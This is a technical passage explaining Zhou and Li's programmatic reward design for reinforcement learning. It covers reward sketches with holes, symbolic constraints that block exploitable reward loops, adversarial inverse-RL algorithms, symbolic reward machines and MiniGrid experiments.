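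The total penalty always stays below the reward for unlocking. If the agent is penalized for the $n$-th closing, then $n$ times the size of the penalty is less than ?2. The maximum number of penalized closings therefore depends on the ratio of ?2 to ?3, and changing either hole can change it, whereas in a weighted sum the designer would have to fix this number in advance. This also makes the program harder to read than it looks. Someone who sees only the line "the agent unlocked the door: pay ?2" might not expect that, with a penalty of 0.1 per closing, lowering ?2 from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the number of penalized closings from three to one.

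The program also makes the task harder for the agent, because it tracks how often the agent has closed the door, a count that the agent's view of the grid doesn't include. The same action in front of the same door can incur a penalty of 0.1 at one moment and none later, and the agent has to cope with the difference or remember what it has done.

### Constraints on the holes

The designer usually knows something about the amounts without knowing their exact values, for example that reaching the goal should be worth more than picking up the key. A *symbolic constraint* $c$ records this knowledge as simple conditions on the holes, which can be combined using "and", "or" and "not". Zhou and Li give a true condition the value 1 and a false one the value −1. "And" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. A hole assignment passes if the result is at least 0. In practice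 they use only "and", so an assignment has to satisfy every condition.

Door Key has five conditions:

| Condition | Purpose, as Zhou and Li label it |
|---|---|
| $c_1$: ?1 is at least as large as every other hole | Reward reaching the goal |
| $c_2$: ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0 | Penalise dropping the unused key |
| $c_3$: ?2 is at least as large as ?3, ?4 and ?5 | Reward unlocking the door |
| $c_4$: ?3 ≤ 0 | Penalise closing the door |
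| $c_5$: ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0 | Mildly penalise toggling the door |

The constraints $c_1$ and $c_3$ rank the goal reward first and the door reward second. They only compare single rewards, but an agent can collect some rewards many times, a problem that $c_2$ addresses.

### The pick-up-and-drop loop

Suppose that picking up the key pays 0.5, dropping it costs 0.3 and reaching the goal pays 1. These values satisfy $c_1$. An agent that alternates between picking up and dropping gains 0.2 per cycle, and if it carries on for ever, its return is

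$$?_4 + \gamma\, ?_5 + \gamma^2\, ?_4 + \gamma^3\, ?_5 + \cdots \;=\; \frac{?_4 + \gamma\, ?_5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to (0.5 − 0.297) / 0.0199, or about 10.2. Even if the episode stops after 100 steps, the loop yields about 6.5. An agent that solves the task earns at most 2.5, since $c_1$ keeps the reward for unlocking the door at or below 1. $c_2$ rules these values out, because 0.5 − 0.3 is greater than 0.

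Raising the penalty for dropping to 0.5 makes $c_2$ hold exactly, and each cycle then adds up to 0 without discounting. With discounting, the loop is still worth (0.5 − 0.495) / 0.0199, or about 0.25, because each drop comes one step after the pick-up it cancels and so counts for slightly less. To bring the loop's value down to 0, the designer would need ?4 + 0.99 × ?5 ≤ 0, which here means a penalty of at least about 0.505.

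The leftover 0.25 is less worrying than it may seem, because an agent that picks up the key and keeps it earns 0.5, twice as much as one that juggles it. Dropping the key loses 0.5, and picking it up again a step later regains only 0.495. So $c_2$ removes the reason to keep juggling, though juggling still earns more than never touching the key.

### The fifth condition

The published version of *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, which Zhou and Li presented at AAAI in 2022, includes only two of the five conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$. All five appear in the appendix of the longer preprint and in the appendix of Zhou and Li's 2022 paper on symbolic reward machines. In both appendices the fifth condition is ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, which doesn't fit its purpose.

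According to the label, the penalty for closing the door should be mild, and the text beside it explains that the penalty should have a limit. But the printed condition sets a minimum instead of a maximum. If the reward for unlocking the door is 0.4, the penalty for closing it must be at least 0.4, so a penalty of 0.5 or even 50 meets the condition, but 0.1 does not.

The condition also disables the guard. For the $n$-th closing, the guard tests whether

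$$n \times {?_3} + {?_2} \;=\; (n-1)\times {?_3} \,+\, ({?_3} + {?_2})$$

is greater than 0. By $c_4$ the first part of the right-hand side is at most 0, and by the printed $c_5$ so is the second. The sum is therefore never greater than 0, and closing the door never costs anything, from the first time onwards. (If the program counts only *earlier* closings, the agent can pay once and never again.) A designer who asks for a penalty of at least 0.4 in this way gets no penalty.

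The likeliest explanation is a reversed sign, and another task in Zhou and Li's 2022 paper supports this. In KeyCorridor, the agent searches several rooms for a key, unlocks another room and picks up an object there. The designer wants to encourage it to open doors, but not so much that it does nothing else. The guard there allows a reward for the $n$-th opening only if

$$n \times (r_{\text{close}} - r_{\text{open}}) + r_{\text{key}} > 0,$$

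where the three amounts are the (negative) reward for closing a door, the reward for opening one and the reward for finding the key. The condition that goes with it is $r_{\text{open}} - r_{\text{close}} \le r_{\text{key}}$. Rearranged, this makes the left-hand side of the guard at least 0 for the first door, so the reward for opening can take effect. For Door Key, the matching condition would be ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0. A penalty of 0.1 with a reward of 0.4 for unlocking would then pass, and the guard would work as in the earlier table.

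In Door Key, the agent can't lock the door again, so it can't earn rewards by unlocking and closing it over and over. The condition as printed resembles $c_2$, though, and could be read as a rule against doing that.

It isn't clear which sign the experiments used. The learning curves in both papers show how well agents did on the task, which doesn't reveal the sign. If the experiments used the printed version, the third line of the sketch gave no reward for any assignment that satisfied the constraint, and the Door Key reward was linear in its holes after all, with four amounts and four counts.

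### The design problem

Zhou and Li collect these pieces in one definition. A *programmatic reward design* problem is a tuple

$$\langle\, e,\; ?_e,\; H,\; c \,\rangle$$

made up of a sketch, its holes, the set of possible assignments and the symbolic constraint. A solution is any program $e[h/?_e]$ with $h$ in $H$ that passes $c$.

This is a weak notion of a solution. If all five holes in Door Key are 0, every condition holds, but the agent never receives a reward. If all five are −1, every condition still holds, but the agent loses 1 for reaching the goal and does best by standing still. None of the conditions requires ?1 to be positive. Zhou and Li point out that solving the design problem does not guarantee an effective reward.

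A designer could rule out both cases by adding "?1 > 0". Zhou and Li use an abstract example to show why reward amounts that look sensible can still fail. A task starts in state A and ends in state B, and another event, C, can happen on the way. The agent has a 1% chance of getting from A straight to B, a 50% chance of getting from A to C, and a 1% chance of getting from C to B. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching B, it rarely sees a reward and learns slowly. If it is also rewarded for reaching C, as a sign of progress, it soon learns to go to C. But the route through C succeeds only 0.5% of the time, half as often as the direct route. Whether rewarding C helps depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

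Zhou and Li add a set of expert demonstrations $E$ to the tuple. The problem is then to find a solution under which a good agent would produce the trajectories in $E$. They acknowledge that the sketch may have no such solution, so their algorithm searches for the best available fit.

### Larger sketches

In Door Key the sketch adds only a little to a weighted sum. Two bigger tasks make more use of the program form.

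In KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li subtract the rewards already given for opening doors from the reward for finding the key. Suppose opening a door gives a reward of 0.1, closing one gives −0.1 and finding the key gives 0.5. The guard above then allows rewards for two doors but not three, because 2 × (−0.2) + 0.5 is greater than 0 and 3 × (−0.2) + 0.5 is not. When the agent finds the key, the program subtracts the 0.2 already given for the two doors and gives the remaining 0.3. An agent that opens two doors on its way to the key therefore receives the same total reward, before discounting, as one that finds the key without any door rewards.

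ObstructedMaze is harder still. Its doors are locked, balls stand in front of them, and the keys are in boxes. Before the agent has unlocked a door, nobody can tell which of its actions were useful. Zhou and Li's program first gives small rewards for opening boxes and for picking up or dropping things, up to a limit. When the agent unlocks a door, the program goes back through the stored trajectory and cancels the small rewards since the previous unlocking. It then rewards four particular steps:

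- opening the box that held the key to this door
- picking up the ball in front of the door for the last time
- picking up the right key for the last time
- dropping a ball for the last time

The reward for opening a box thus depends on what the agent does later. A weighted sum of features of the current state and action cannot express this. Because the reward depends on later actions, the agent also has to store its experience and let the program revise it, so the method doesn't suit every learning algorithm.

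### Comparison with other ways of getting a reward

Setting a reward by hand leaves every choice to the designer. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) describes this as inherently challenging because the same reward has to encourage the right behaviour and prevent the wrong behaviour. Symbolic constraints would help even without demonstrations. Checking $c_2$ takes one addition and would have caught the designer's mistake of choosing 0.2 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it.

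Zhou and Li compare the designer's work on a sketch to supplying features for IRL. The comparison is fair, and the two methods are close. In IRL, a designer can also add past events to the state and define features for them, and can impose a condition such as $c_2$ on the weights of a sum as easily as on the holes of a sketch. But a plain weighted sum has no guards with open thresholds and no rewards that change in light of later events. The difference between a sketch and a neural network is larger, because $c_2$ would have nothing to apply to in the network.

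However, a sketch can fail if its designer makes a mistake in the constraint. The constraint takes precedence over the demonstrations, so no number of them will correct the mistake. The printed $c_5$ appears to be such a mistake.

| Approach | Who supplies the structure | Who supplies the numbers | Errors it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set reward | The designer | The designer | Amounts that make a loop pay; missing or irrelevant events |
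| IRL with a weighted sum | The designer, as a list of features | An algorithm, from demonstrations | A missing feature, for which the other weights compensate; thresholds fixed at the wrong value |
| IRL with a neural network | The network, within the inputs and architecture that the designer chose | An algorithm, from demonstrations | Wrong rewards in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, which nobody can spot by reading the network |
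| Reward sketch | The designer, as a program with holes | An algorithm, from demonstrations, within the designer's constraint | A missing event or a wrong guard; a constraint that excludes the right amounts; amounts that the demonstrations don't settle |

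## 2021 and 2022: two algorithms that fill the holes from demonstrations

Some assignments, such as 0 for every hole, satisfy the symbolic constraint for Door Key but give an agent nothing to learn from, so demonstrations are needed to narrow the choice. Zhou and Li published two algorithms that use demonstrations, one in 2021 for reward programs and one in 2022 for automata with holes. Both train three components together: an agent, a neural network that computes a separate reward, and a sampler that proposes values for the holes.

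### Why gradients do not pass through the program

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm computes how a small change in each number in the network would affect the error, then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for a hole inside a guard. In the Door Key sketch, ?2 helps determine how many door closings are penalized, but a tiny change in ?2 rarely changes whether the guard is true. The derivative of the total penalty with respect to ?2 is therefore 0 almost everywhere, so it would not show which way to adjust ?2.

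Zhou and Li adjust a probability distribution over assignments instead of a single assignment. They sample from a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each hole. Suppose a program's score jumps when ?2 passes 0.3. The average score over a Gaussian of ?2 values still changes smoothly as the mean moves, because the share of values on each side of 0.3 changes smoothly. The algorithm can estimate the slope of this average by scoring a few sampled programs.

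The estimate is noisy. If the holes appear only as reward amounts, sampling has no benefit, because the total reward is a weighted sum and its gradient can be computed exactly.

### The 2021 algorithm: a distribution over trajectories

To score a program, the 2021 algorithm asks how closely the behaviour it implies resembles the expert's. Let $l$ be a complete program and $l(\tau)$ the sum of its rewards along a trajectory $\tau$. The program implies the distribution

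$$p(\tau \mid l) = \frac{p(\tau)\,\exp(l(\tau))}{Z_l}, \qquad Z_l = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\,\exp(l(\tau)),$$

where $p(\tau)$ covers only the environment's part, the probability that it responds to the actions as it does in $\tau$. (The definition in print has an extra factor of $p(\tau)$ in $Z_l$, but a derivation in the appendix of Zhou and Li's preprint uses the form given here.) This is the maximum-entropy distribution of Ziebart and colleagues with a program in place of the weighted sum.

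The earlier toy version of Door Key has only three possible trajectories, all equally likely under the environment's dynamics. If a program gives 1 for reaching the goal, 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.5 for dropping it, going straight to the goal with the key earns 1.5. Dropping the key once and picking it up again on the way also earns 1.5, and never touching the key earns 0. The program therefore gives the three trajectories probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, but the expert follows them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The program satisfies the constraint ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0 but fits the demonstrations badly. Raising the goal reward to 1.58 and the penalty for dropping the key to 2.58 would make the probabilities match the expert's.

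Zhou and Li define the problem as finding a program that satisfies the constraint and makes $p(\tau \mid l)$ equal the expert's distribution for every trajectory. In the real Door Key, no assignment can do this. The sketch gives 0 for every step on which no listed event happens, so an agent that walks straight to the key gets the same total reward as one that wanders there. If the environment is deterministic, the two trajectories are equally likely under every assignment, but an expert rarely wanders. The algorithm can therefore only approximate the expert's distribution.

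The definition also requires the match to hold without dividing by $Z_l$. Then $\exp(l(\tau))$ has to equal the product of the expert's action probabilities, so $l(\tau)$ can never be positive. But a designer wants positive numbers for progress. The sampler therefore learns one more number, $\log \hat z$, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward at every step when it scores a program. The agent still trains on the original rewards, which Zhou and Li justify by saying that $\hat z$ is constant. But the total subtracted grows with the length of the episode, so the scored program includes a time penalty that is missing from the agent's training rewards. If $\log \hat z$ is 0.1, a success after 20 steps loses 2 and a failure after 100 steps loses 10.

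### The neural reward as adversary

The algorithm doesn't compare the two distributions directly. It trains a network $f$ to tell them apart, as in adversarial IRL. For a step with the program's reward $l_t$, the estimated probability that the step comes from the expert is

$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \exp l_t}.$$

The discriminator of Fu, Luo and Levine uses the agent's action probability in place of $\exp l_t$. If $f$ is −0.1 and the program's reward, after the subtraction, is −1.1, then $D$ is 0.73. When the two rewards are equal, $D$ is 0.5.

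The network learns to make $D$ high on the demonstrations and low on trajectories that the program makes likely. The sampler learns to cause errors. It favours programs with a high value of

$$J(l) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid l)}\Big[\sum_t \log D\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim E}\Big[\sum_t \log (1-D)\Big],$$

where $E$ is the set of demonstrations. The second term is high if the program rewards the expert's steps generously compared with $f$. The first is high if $f$ rewards the steps in the program's own likely trajectories generously compared with the program.

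In both versions of the 2021 paper, the formula for the network's objective differs from this description by using $f$ instead of $\exp f$ as the numerator for expert steps. This must be a slip, because $f$ is the logarithm of a probability and never positive, so the printed fraction could not be a probability.

### Reusing the agent's trajectories

The first term of $J(l)$ is an average over trajectories drawn from $p(\tau \mid l)$. Drawing them directly would mean working out how an agent behaves under each candidate program, which is expensive. The algorithm instead reuses trajectories from the current agent and gives each one a weight to correct for the difference. This is *importance sampling*. The weight of trajectory $\tau_i$ is

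$$w_i = \frac{\exp(l(\tau_i))}{\pi_A(\tau_i)},$$

where $\pi_A(\tau_i)$ is the product of the agent's action probabilities. The environment's probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so the algorithm doesn't have to know them. It doesn't know $Z_l$ either, so it divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which makes the method *self-normalised*. Here is the calculation for three short trajectories:

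| Program's total reward | Agent's probability | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 135.9 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 33.0 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 6% |

The first trajectory counts most because the program rates it highly and the agent rarely produces it.

In long episodes, the weights can differ greatly between trajectories. Suppose two trajectories of 100 steps have the same total reward, and the agent gave its actions a typical probability of 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other. The second then weighs about 130,000 times as much as the first. An estimate based on many trajectories can therefore depend on a single one in which the agent acted unusually.

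Zhou and Li prove a theorem about accuracy, but it applies to an alternative estimator that uses separate batches of trajectories for the top and bottom of the fraction. It shows that larger batches make the estimate more likely to be close to the true value. However, the bound contains the square of the smallest probability that the agent gives to any possible trajectory. If every action has a probability of at least 1% and an episode lasts 100 steps, that smallest probability could be as low as $10^{-200}$. In that case the theorem would require something like $10^{400}$ trajectories, so it gives no useful assurance for a task like Door Key.

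### The evidence lower bound

The sampler needs an objective that combines $J(l)$ with the designer's constraint. Zhou and Li derive one from Bayes' rule. They treat "the discriminator misclassifies the trajectories" as if somebody had observed it, and ask which programs make it likely:

$$p(l \mid \text{errors}, c) \;\propto\; p(\text{errors} \mid l)\; p(l \mid c).$$

The prior $p(l \mid c)$ is uniform over the programs that satisfy the constraint $c$ and 0 for all others. Computing the left-hand side exactly is infeasible, so the algorithm looks for the Gaussian $q$ closest to it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and positive otherwise. For any $q$,

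$$\log p(\text{errors} \mid c) = \text{ELBO}(q) + D_{KL}\big(q(l)\,\|\,p(l \mid \text{errors}, c)\big).$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the first term on the right lowers the second by the same amount. The first term is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), so named because the divergence is never negative. The algorithm works with

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q}[J(l)] + \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q}[\log p(l \mid c)] + H(q),$$

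where $J(l)$ stands in for $\log p(\text{errors} \mid l)$, which is at least as large. The entropy $H(q)$ is higher for a wider Gaussian and keeps the sampler from settling on one assignment too early.

### How the constraint enters training

The middle term causes trouble. It is minus infinity if $q$ gives any probability at all to a forbidden assignment, and a Gaussian gives some probability to every region. Zhou and Li replace the term with a penalty that looks only at the sampler's mean. They first rewrite each condition as $u \le 0$, where $u$ is a linear function of the holes. For the condition on dropping the key, $u = {?_4} + {?_5}$. The penalty for each condition is

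$$-\log\big(1 - \text{sigmoid}(\max(u, 0))\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\max(u,0)}\big).$$

If the mean satisfies the condition, the penalty is constant at 0.69 and has no effect on the holes. If the mean is 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.3 for dropping it, $u$ is 0.2. The penalty is then 0.80 with a slope of 0.55, which pushes both means down equally. Zhou and Li set the weight of the penalty to 100 million, so it outweighs the demonstrations until the mean satisfies every condition. The gradient of this penalty can be computed directly, without sampling.

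Individual sampled programs can still violate the constraints. If the means for picking up and dropping the key add up to −0.1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 24% of the sampled programs make juggling profitable. This does limited harm because the agent trains on the program at the mean, which is also the program the algorithm returns. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the final mean satisfies the constraint, but the designer can check by substituting its values into the conditions.

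### The training loop

One round of the 2021 algorithm has six steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records a batch of trajectories.
2. The program at the sampler's mean, which is the most likely program, computes the rewards for them.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's policy with those rewards. Zhou and Li use PPO or adversarially guided actor-critic (AGAC), which adds an incentive to explore.
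4. The sampler draws 16 hole assignments, and the 16 resulting programs compute rewards for the same trajectories.
5. The network $f$ takes a gradient step towards classifying correctly.
6. The sampler takes a gradient step that raises the ELBO, with the penalty in place of its constraint term.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the most likely program and the trained policy.

The loop updates the policy once per round, under a program that may change in the next round, instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate program. This keeps the amount of computation manageable, but the sampler always learns from an agent whose training is unfinished.

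Step 4 could still be slow, because the Door Key sketch searches the history for earlier closings and the ObstructedMaze sketch searches for the box that held a particular key. Zhou and Li save time by running the sketch once on each trajectory with the holes unfilled. The program then counts the closings once instead of 16 times, and each assignment needs only a little arithmetic.

The sampler is a neural network with two hidden layers. Its input is always the same list of twenty 1s, so the network only encodes one mean and one variance for each hole, which could be stored directly.

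### Symbolic reward machines

The 2022 algorithm fills holes in an automaton instead of a program. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that people usually have to program the reward function, and argue that the agent could learn from fewer samples if it could see the program's structure. They propose exposing that structure with a finite automaton.

The definition in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has a finite set $U$ of machine states, including an initial state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that the agent can't recover from. It also has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of propositions, such as "the agent has just unlocked the door". Two functions make the machine run:

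$$\delta^u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U, \qquad \delta^r : U \times U \to \mathbb{R}.$$

The first determines the next machine state from the current one and the set of true propositions. The second gives a fixed reward for the move. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes a more general version, in which each machine state outputs a reward function of the environment's state, the action and the next state.

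Such a machine stores only its current state. To penalise the first three closings of a door, it needs separate states for zero, one, two and three closings, and the designer has to choose the limit of three in advance.

Zhou and Li's symbolic reward machine removes this limit. It is a tuple $\langle Q, \Psi, \mathcal{R}, \delta, q_0, Acc \rangle$:

- $Q$ is the set of machine states, with an initial state $q_0$ and accepting states $Acc$.
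- $\Psi$ is a set of guards. Each guard takes the whole trajectory so far and returns true or false.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of reward functions. Each takes the whole trajectory so far and returns a number.
- $\delta$ is a set of rules $(q, \psi, r, q')$. If the machine is in state $q$ and the guard $\psi$ is true, it pays the reward that $r$ computes and moves to $q'$.

Guards and rewards can both contain holes. If no guard is true, the machine stays where it is and pays a constant such as 0. It is *deterministic* if at most one rule can apply at a time. The Door Key sketch can be written in this form:

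| Machine state | Guard | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlocking | The agent picked up the key | ?4 | Before unlocking |
| Before unlocking | The agent dropped the key | ?5 | Before unlocking |
| Before unlocking | The agent unlocked the door | ?2 | After unlocking |
| After unlocking | The agent closed the door, and closings × ?3 + ?2 > 0 | ?3 | After unlocking |
| After unlocking | The agent reached the goal | ?1 | End |

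The machine state replaces the sketch's test of whether the agent has already unlocked the door, but the guard on closing the door still depends on a count from the history.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that this design is more complicated than necessary, because a single reward function that can read the whole history could do everything without an automaton. They are right about what the formalism can express. The 2021 sketches are such functions, and Zhou and Li had already shown how to write an automaton as a sketch with one extra variable for the machine state. But the automaton adds a diagram of the task's stages, which may be easier to check than code.

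Krug and Neider also object that the user still has to supply the states and transitions. Their own machines have the same name but a different definition, and read only the environment's current state. One of their algorithms also learns the structure, by comparing the machine's rewards with the environment's and revising the machine when they differ. This requires an environment that already gives the right reward, which a designer who turns to demonstrations doesn't have.

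But their restriction makes the reward depend only on the environment's state and the machine's state, which lets Krug and Neider prove that a version of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of values, converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. With Zhou and Li's machines, the combined state includes the whole trajectory, so the table would need an entry for every possible history. Their agent also doesn't see the machine's state.

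### The 2022 algorithm: a noisy reward in the middle

For symbolic reward machines, Zhou and Li instead define a solution as an assignment that satisfies the constraint and under which the demonstrations earn at least as much on average as any policy. The second requirement is the basic condition of IRL, and setting every hole to 0 satisfies it in Door Key. The 2021 definition rules out that assignment because, with every hole at 0, the expert's trajectories would be no more likely than equally long ones with random actions. In practice, the 2022 algorithm optimises an objective that is more informative than the 2022 definition.

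The approach places a hidden quantity, a noisy copy of the program's rewards, between the program and the discriminator. The holes determine the program's reward $l_t$ at each step. The approach then adds random noise $\epsilon$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the discriminator classifies the trajectory from the noisy rewards $l_t + \epsilon$. Zhou and Li call the approach hierarchical because of these layers.

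Averaging over every possible noisy reward is infeasible, so a neural reward $f$ generates the noisy rewards instead. The discriminator, $D_\epsilon$, is the one from adversarial IRL with $f(s,a)+\epsilon$ in place of $f(s,a)$. Using $f$ in this way gives a lower bound on how likely the correct labels are under a program $l$:

$$\log p(\text{correct labels} \mid l) \;\ge\; \max_f \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[J_{adv}(D_\epsilon)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[D_{KL}(p_f(\tau)\,\|\,p_l(\tau))\big] \Big\}.$$

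Here $J_{adv}$ is the usual measure of how well a discriminator separates the expert's steps from the agent's. The second term compares the noisy rewards around $f$ with those around $l$, averaged over the agent's trajectories and the demonstrations. Zhou and Li state that it is proportional to the squared error

$$\sum_t \big(l_t - f(s_t,a_t)\big)^2.$$

This is correct if the noise at each step is independent. But Zhou and Li write that they add the same noise to every step of a trajectory. The divergence would then be infinite unless $l$ and $f$ differed by the same amount at every step. The squared error is still a sensible measure of the gap, but it doesn't follow from the model as they describe it.

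The program appears only in the squared error, so the sampler learns from the demonstrations only to propose programs whose rewards are close to $f$. The network $f$ has to separate the expert from the agent while staying close to rewards that the automaton can produce. In their conference talk, Zhou and Li reduce the loop to three steps: train $f$ to discriminate, fit the sampler to $f$, and train the agent with the most likely machine. The 2022 algorithm keeps the constraint penalty from 2021 and still evaluates the parts without holes only once.

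The signs in the pseudocode are unreliable. As printed, its updates would increase the squared error between the program and the neural reward. According to the text, the sampler minimises this error, and only that reading makes sense.

### One sampler update by hand

Both algorithms estimate the sampler's gradient with the same identity. For a Gaussian $q$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any cost $C(h)$ of an assignment $h$,

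$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}[C(h)] = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\Big[C(h)\,\frac{\partial \log q(h)}{\partial \mu}\Big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C(h_k)\,\frac{h_k-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the *score-function gradient*. It differentiates the Gaussian and never the program, so it works for any program that the algorithm can run.

Consider a machine with a single hole, ?2 for unlocking the door, and a trajectory in which the agent unlocks the door once. The sampler has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose the neural reward for the unlocking step is −0.1. Since $f$ is never positive, the 2022 algorithm also shifts the program's rewards by a learned constant before comparing them. If the constant is 0.6, an assignment $h$ becomes $h - 0.6$ and matches the neural reward exactly at $h = 0.5$. The cost is therefore $(h - 0.5)^2$, leaving out the other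 steps. Let the sampler draw 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

| Sample | Cost | (Sample − mean) ÷ variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | −5 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |

The average product is −0.13, so raising the mean should lower the cost. With a step size of 0.3, the mean moves from 0.4 to 0.44. The exact slope is −0.2, so the estimate from three samples has the right sign and about two-thirds of the right size.

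A different draw could have moved the mean the wrong way. For example, samples of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give an average product of about +0.02, which would lower the mean to 0.395. This can happen when all the samples fall on one side of the mean, because costs are never negative and so every sample pushes the mean away from itself. With 16 samples and small steps, such errors should mostly cancel over many rounds.

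If $f$ has reached its ideal value in adversarial IRL, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, then a reward of −0.1 means that the expert unlocks the door about 90% of the time when it is possible. If the constant of 0.6 comes from matching ordinary steps, the expert's actions on those steps have a probability of about 55%. The value 0.5 for ?2 is roughly ln(0.9 ÷ 0.55). It measures how much more predictable the expert is when unlocking the door than at other times, which may have little to do with how much unlocking the door is worth. The designer's constraint can partly correct this, for example by requiring the goal reward to be the largest.

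### What each algorithm optimises, and what is proved

| | 2021 algorithm | 2022 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer writes | A program with holes | A symbolic reward machine with holes |
| What the discriminator compares with the neural reward | The program's reward | The agent's action probability |
| What the sampler learns to do | Make the discriminator wrong | Match the neural reward |
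| Trajectories for scoring programs | Demonstrations, and the agent's with importance weights | Demonstrations and the agent's, without weights |
| Theorem | Accuracy of an alternative estimator | A stationary point of the contest between agent and neural reward |

The 2021 algorithm trains the program in competition with the neural reward, whereas the 2022 algorithm fits the program's output to the neural reward by squared error. Fitting by squared error is ordinary regression, so the 2022 version is easier to analyse. It also avoids the unstable importance weights.

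The theorem in the 2022 paper concerns the noisy discriminator. Zhou and Li consider a contest in which $f$ is trained to separate the expert from the agent and the agent is trained to prevent this. They show that the contest is in balance when the agent acts exactly like the expert and $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The proof fixes one side at this point and checks that the slope for the other is zero there. It doesn't show that training reaches the point. Without noise, this $f$ is the best response to any agent, but with noise the proof assumes that the agent already matches the expert.

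More importantly, the algorithm trains its agent on the most likely reward machine, not on the discriminator as the theorem assumes, so it doesn't run the contest in the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover the holes. Neither paper proves that its algorithm converges, that the returned numbers solve the problem it defines, or that an agent trained on them will do the task.

Several steps are heuristics that seem reasonable, such as checking the constraint only at the mean and alternating single gradient steps. Using one Gaussian for all the holes is riskier when guards contain holes, because good assignments can then lie in separate regions. A Gaussian that covers two such regions has its mean between them, and the agent trains on the program at the mean even if that program is worse than those in either region.

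The width of the Gaussian also doesn't measure how certain the demonstrations make the answer. In the one-hole example, the expected cost is $(\mu - 0.5)^2 + \sigma^2$, so minimizing it alone would shrink $\sigma$ to 0. The entropy term, which Zhou and Li weight at 0.01, keeps $\sigma$ at about 0.07. Ten more demonstrations of the same kind would leave $\sigma$ unchanged, because the cost is an average over trajectories and doesn't grow with their number.

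## 2021 to 2023: learned numbers compared with random and hand-set ones

The evidence that the inferred numbers help an agent learn comes from experiments, since no theorem shows that they do. Zhou and Li tested both algorithms in similar experiments on the MiniGrid tasks DoorKey, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. They compared the inferred numbers with the environment's default reward, numbers they set by hand, and random numbers that satisfy the designer's constraint.

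### The set-up

For each task, Zhou and Li wrote the structure and the constraint and took 10 demonstrations from a small grid. On that grid, the algorithm filled the holes in the program. They then used the finished reward to train new agents on larger grids.

| Task | Grid for inferring the numbers | Grid for reusing them |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 |
| KeyCorridor | 7 by 7 | 10 by 10 and 16 by 16 |
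| ObstructedMaze | Two rooms | Nine rooms |

They measured performance by the average return under the default reward, which an agent receives only for finishing the task. No episode can return more than 1, so an average of 0.8 means the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. They measured learning speed by the number of *frames*, or environment steps, an agent needs to reach a given return. Zhou and Li's algorithms train agents on the program's rewards, and the default reward serves only to compare these agents with others.

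Three of the baselines, PPO, AGAC and RIDE, trained on the default reward, to which RIDE adds a bonus for exploring. The other two, GAIL and GAN-GCL, are IRL methods that learn a neural reward from demonstrations. Zhou and Li tried each agent with and without memory in its network and reported whichever version did better.

### Learning speed and transfer

On all three small grids, agents reached high returns in fewer frames with Zhou and Li's algorithms than with the default reward. The KeyCorridor result is the most notable, because AGAC, previously the best method there, needed significantly more frames. GAIL, GAN-GCL and RIDE failed on DoorKey, with returns close to zero, and Zhou and Li report in their 2022 paper that these methods also failed on the other two tasks.

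Zhou and Li present these results as learning curves. They don't state in either paper's text how many frames the agents saved or how many training runs each curve is based on. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents learned faster, but not a claim about how much faster or how reliably.

The inferred numbers also worked on the larger grids, where new agents again needed fewer frames than agents trained on the default reward. This makes sense because the reward depends on events, and unlocking a door is the same event on a grid of any size. But the KeyCorridor guard uses the inferred numbers to limit how many door openings earn a reward, and Zhou and Li expect the program to carry over only if the number of doors doesn't change too much. For the nine-room ObstructedMaze, the 2022 paper uses one of three structures that Zhou and Li had designed, but not the one that did best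 on two rooms.

### From ten demonstrations to one

Zhou and Li reduced the number of demonstrations and counted the frames that agents needed to reach a fixed return. On DoorKey and KeyCorridor, one demonstration worked as well as ten with both algorithms.

The number of demonstrations needed on ObstructedMaze differs between the papers. With the 2021 algorithm, performance changed little down to six demonstrations and fell drastically below that, which Zhou and Li tentatively attribute to the task's complexity. With the 2022 algorithm, a single demonstration was enough to reach a return of 0.7. The 2022 algorithm may use demonstrations better because it avoids the unstable importance weights. But Zhou and Li also changed details of the ObstructedMaze constraint between the papers, and chance could account for part of the difference, since there is no measure of the variation between runs.

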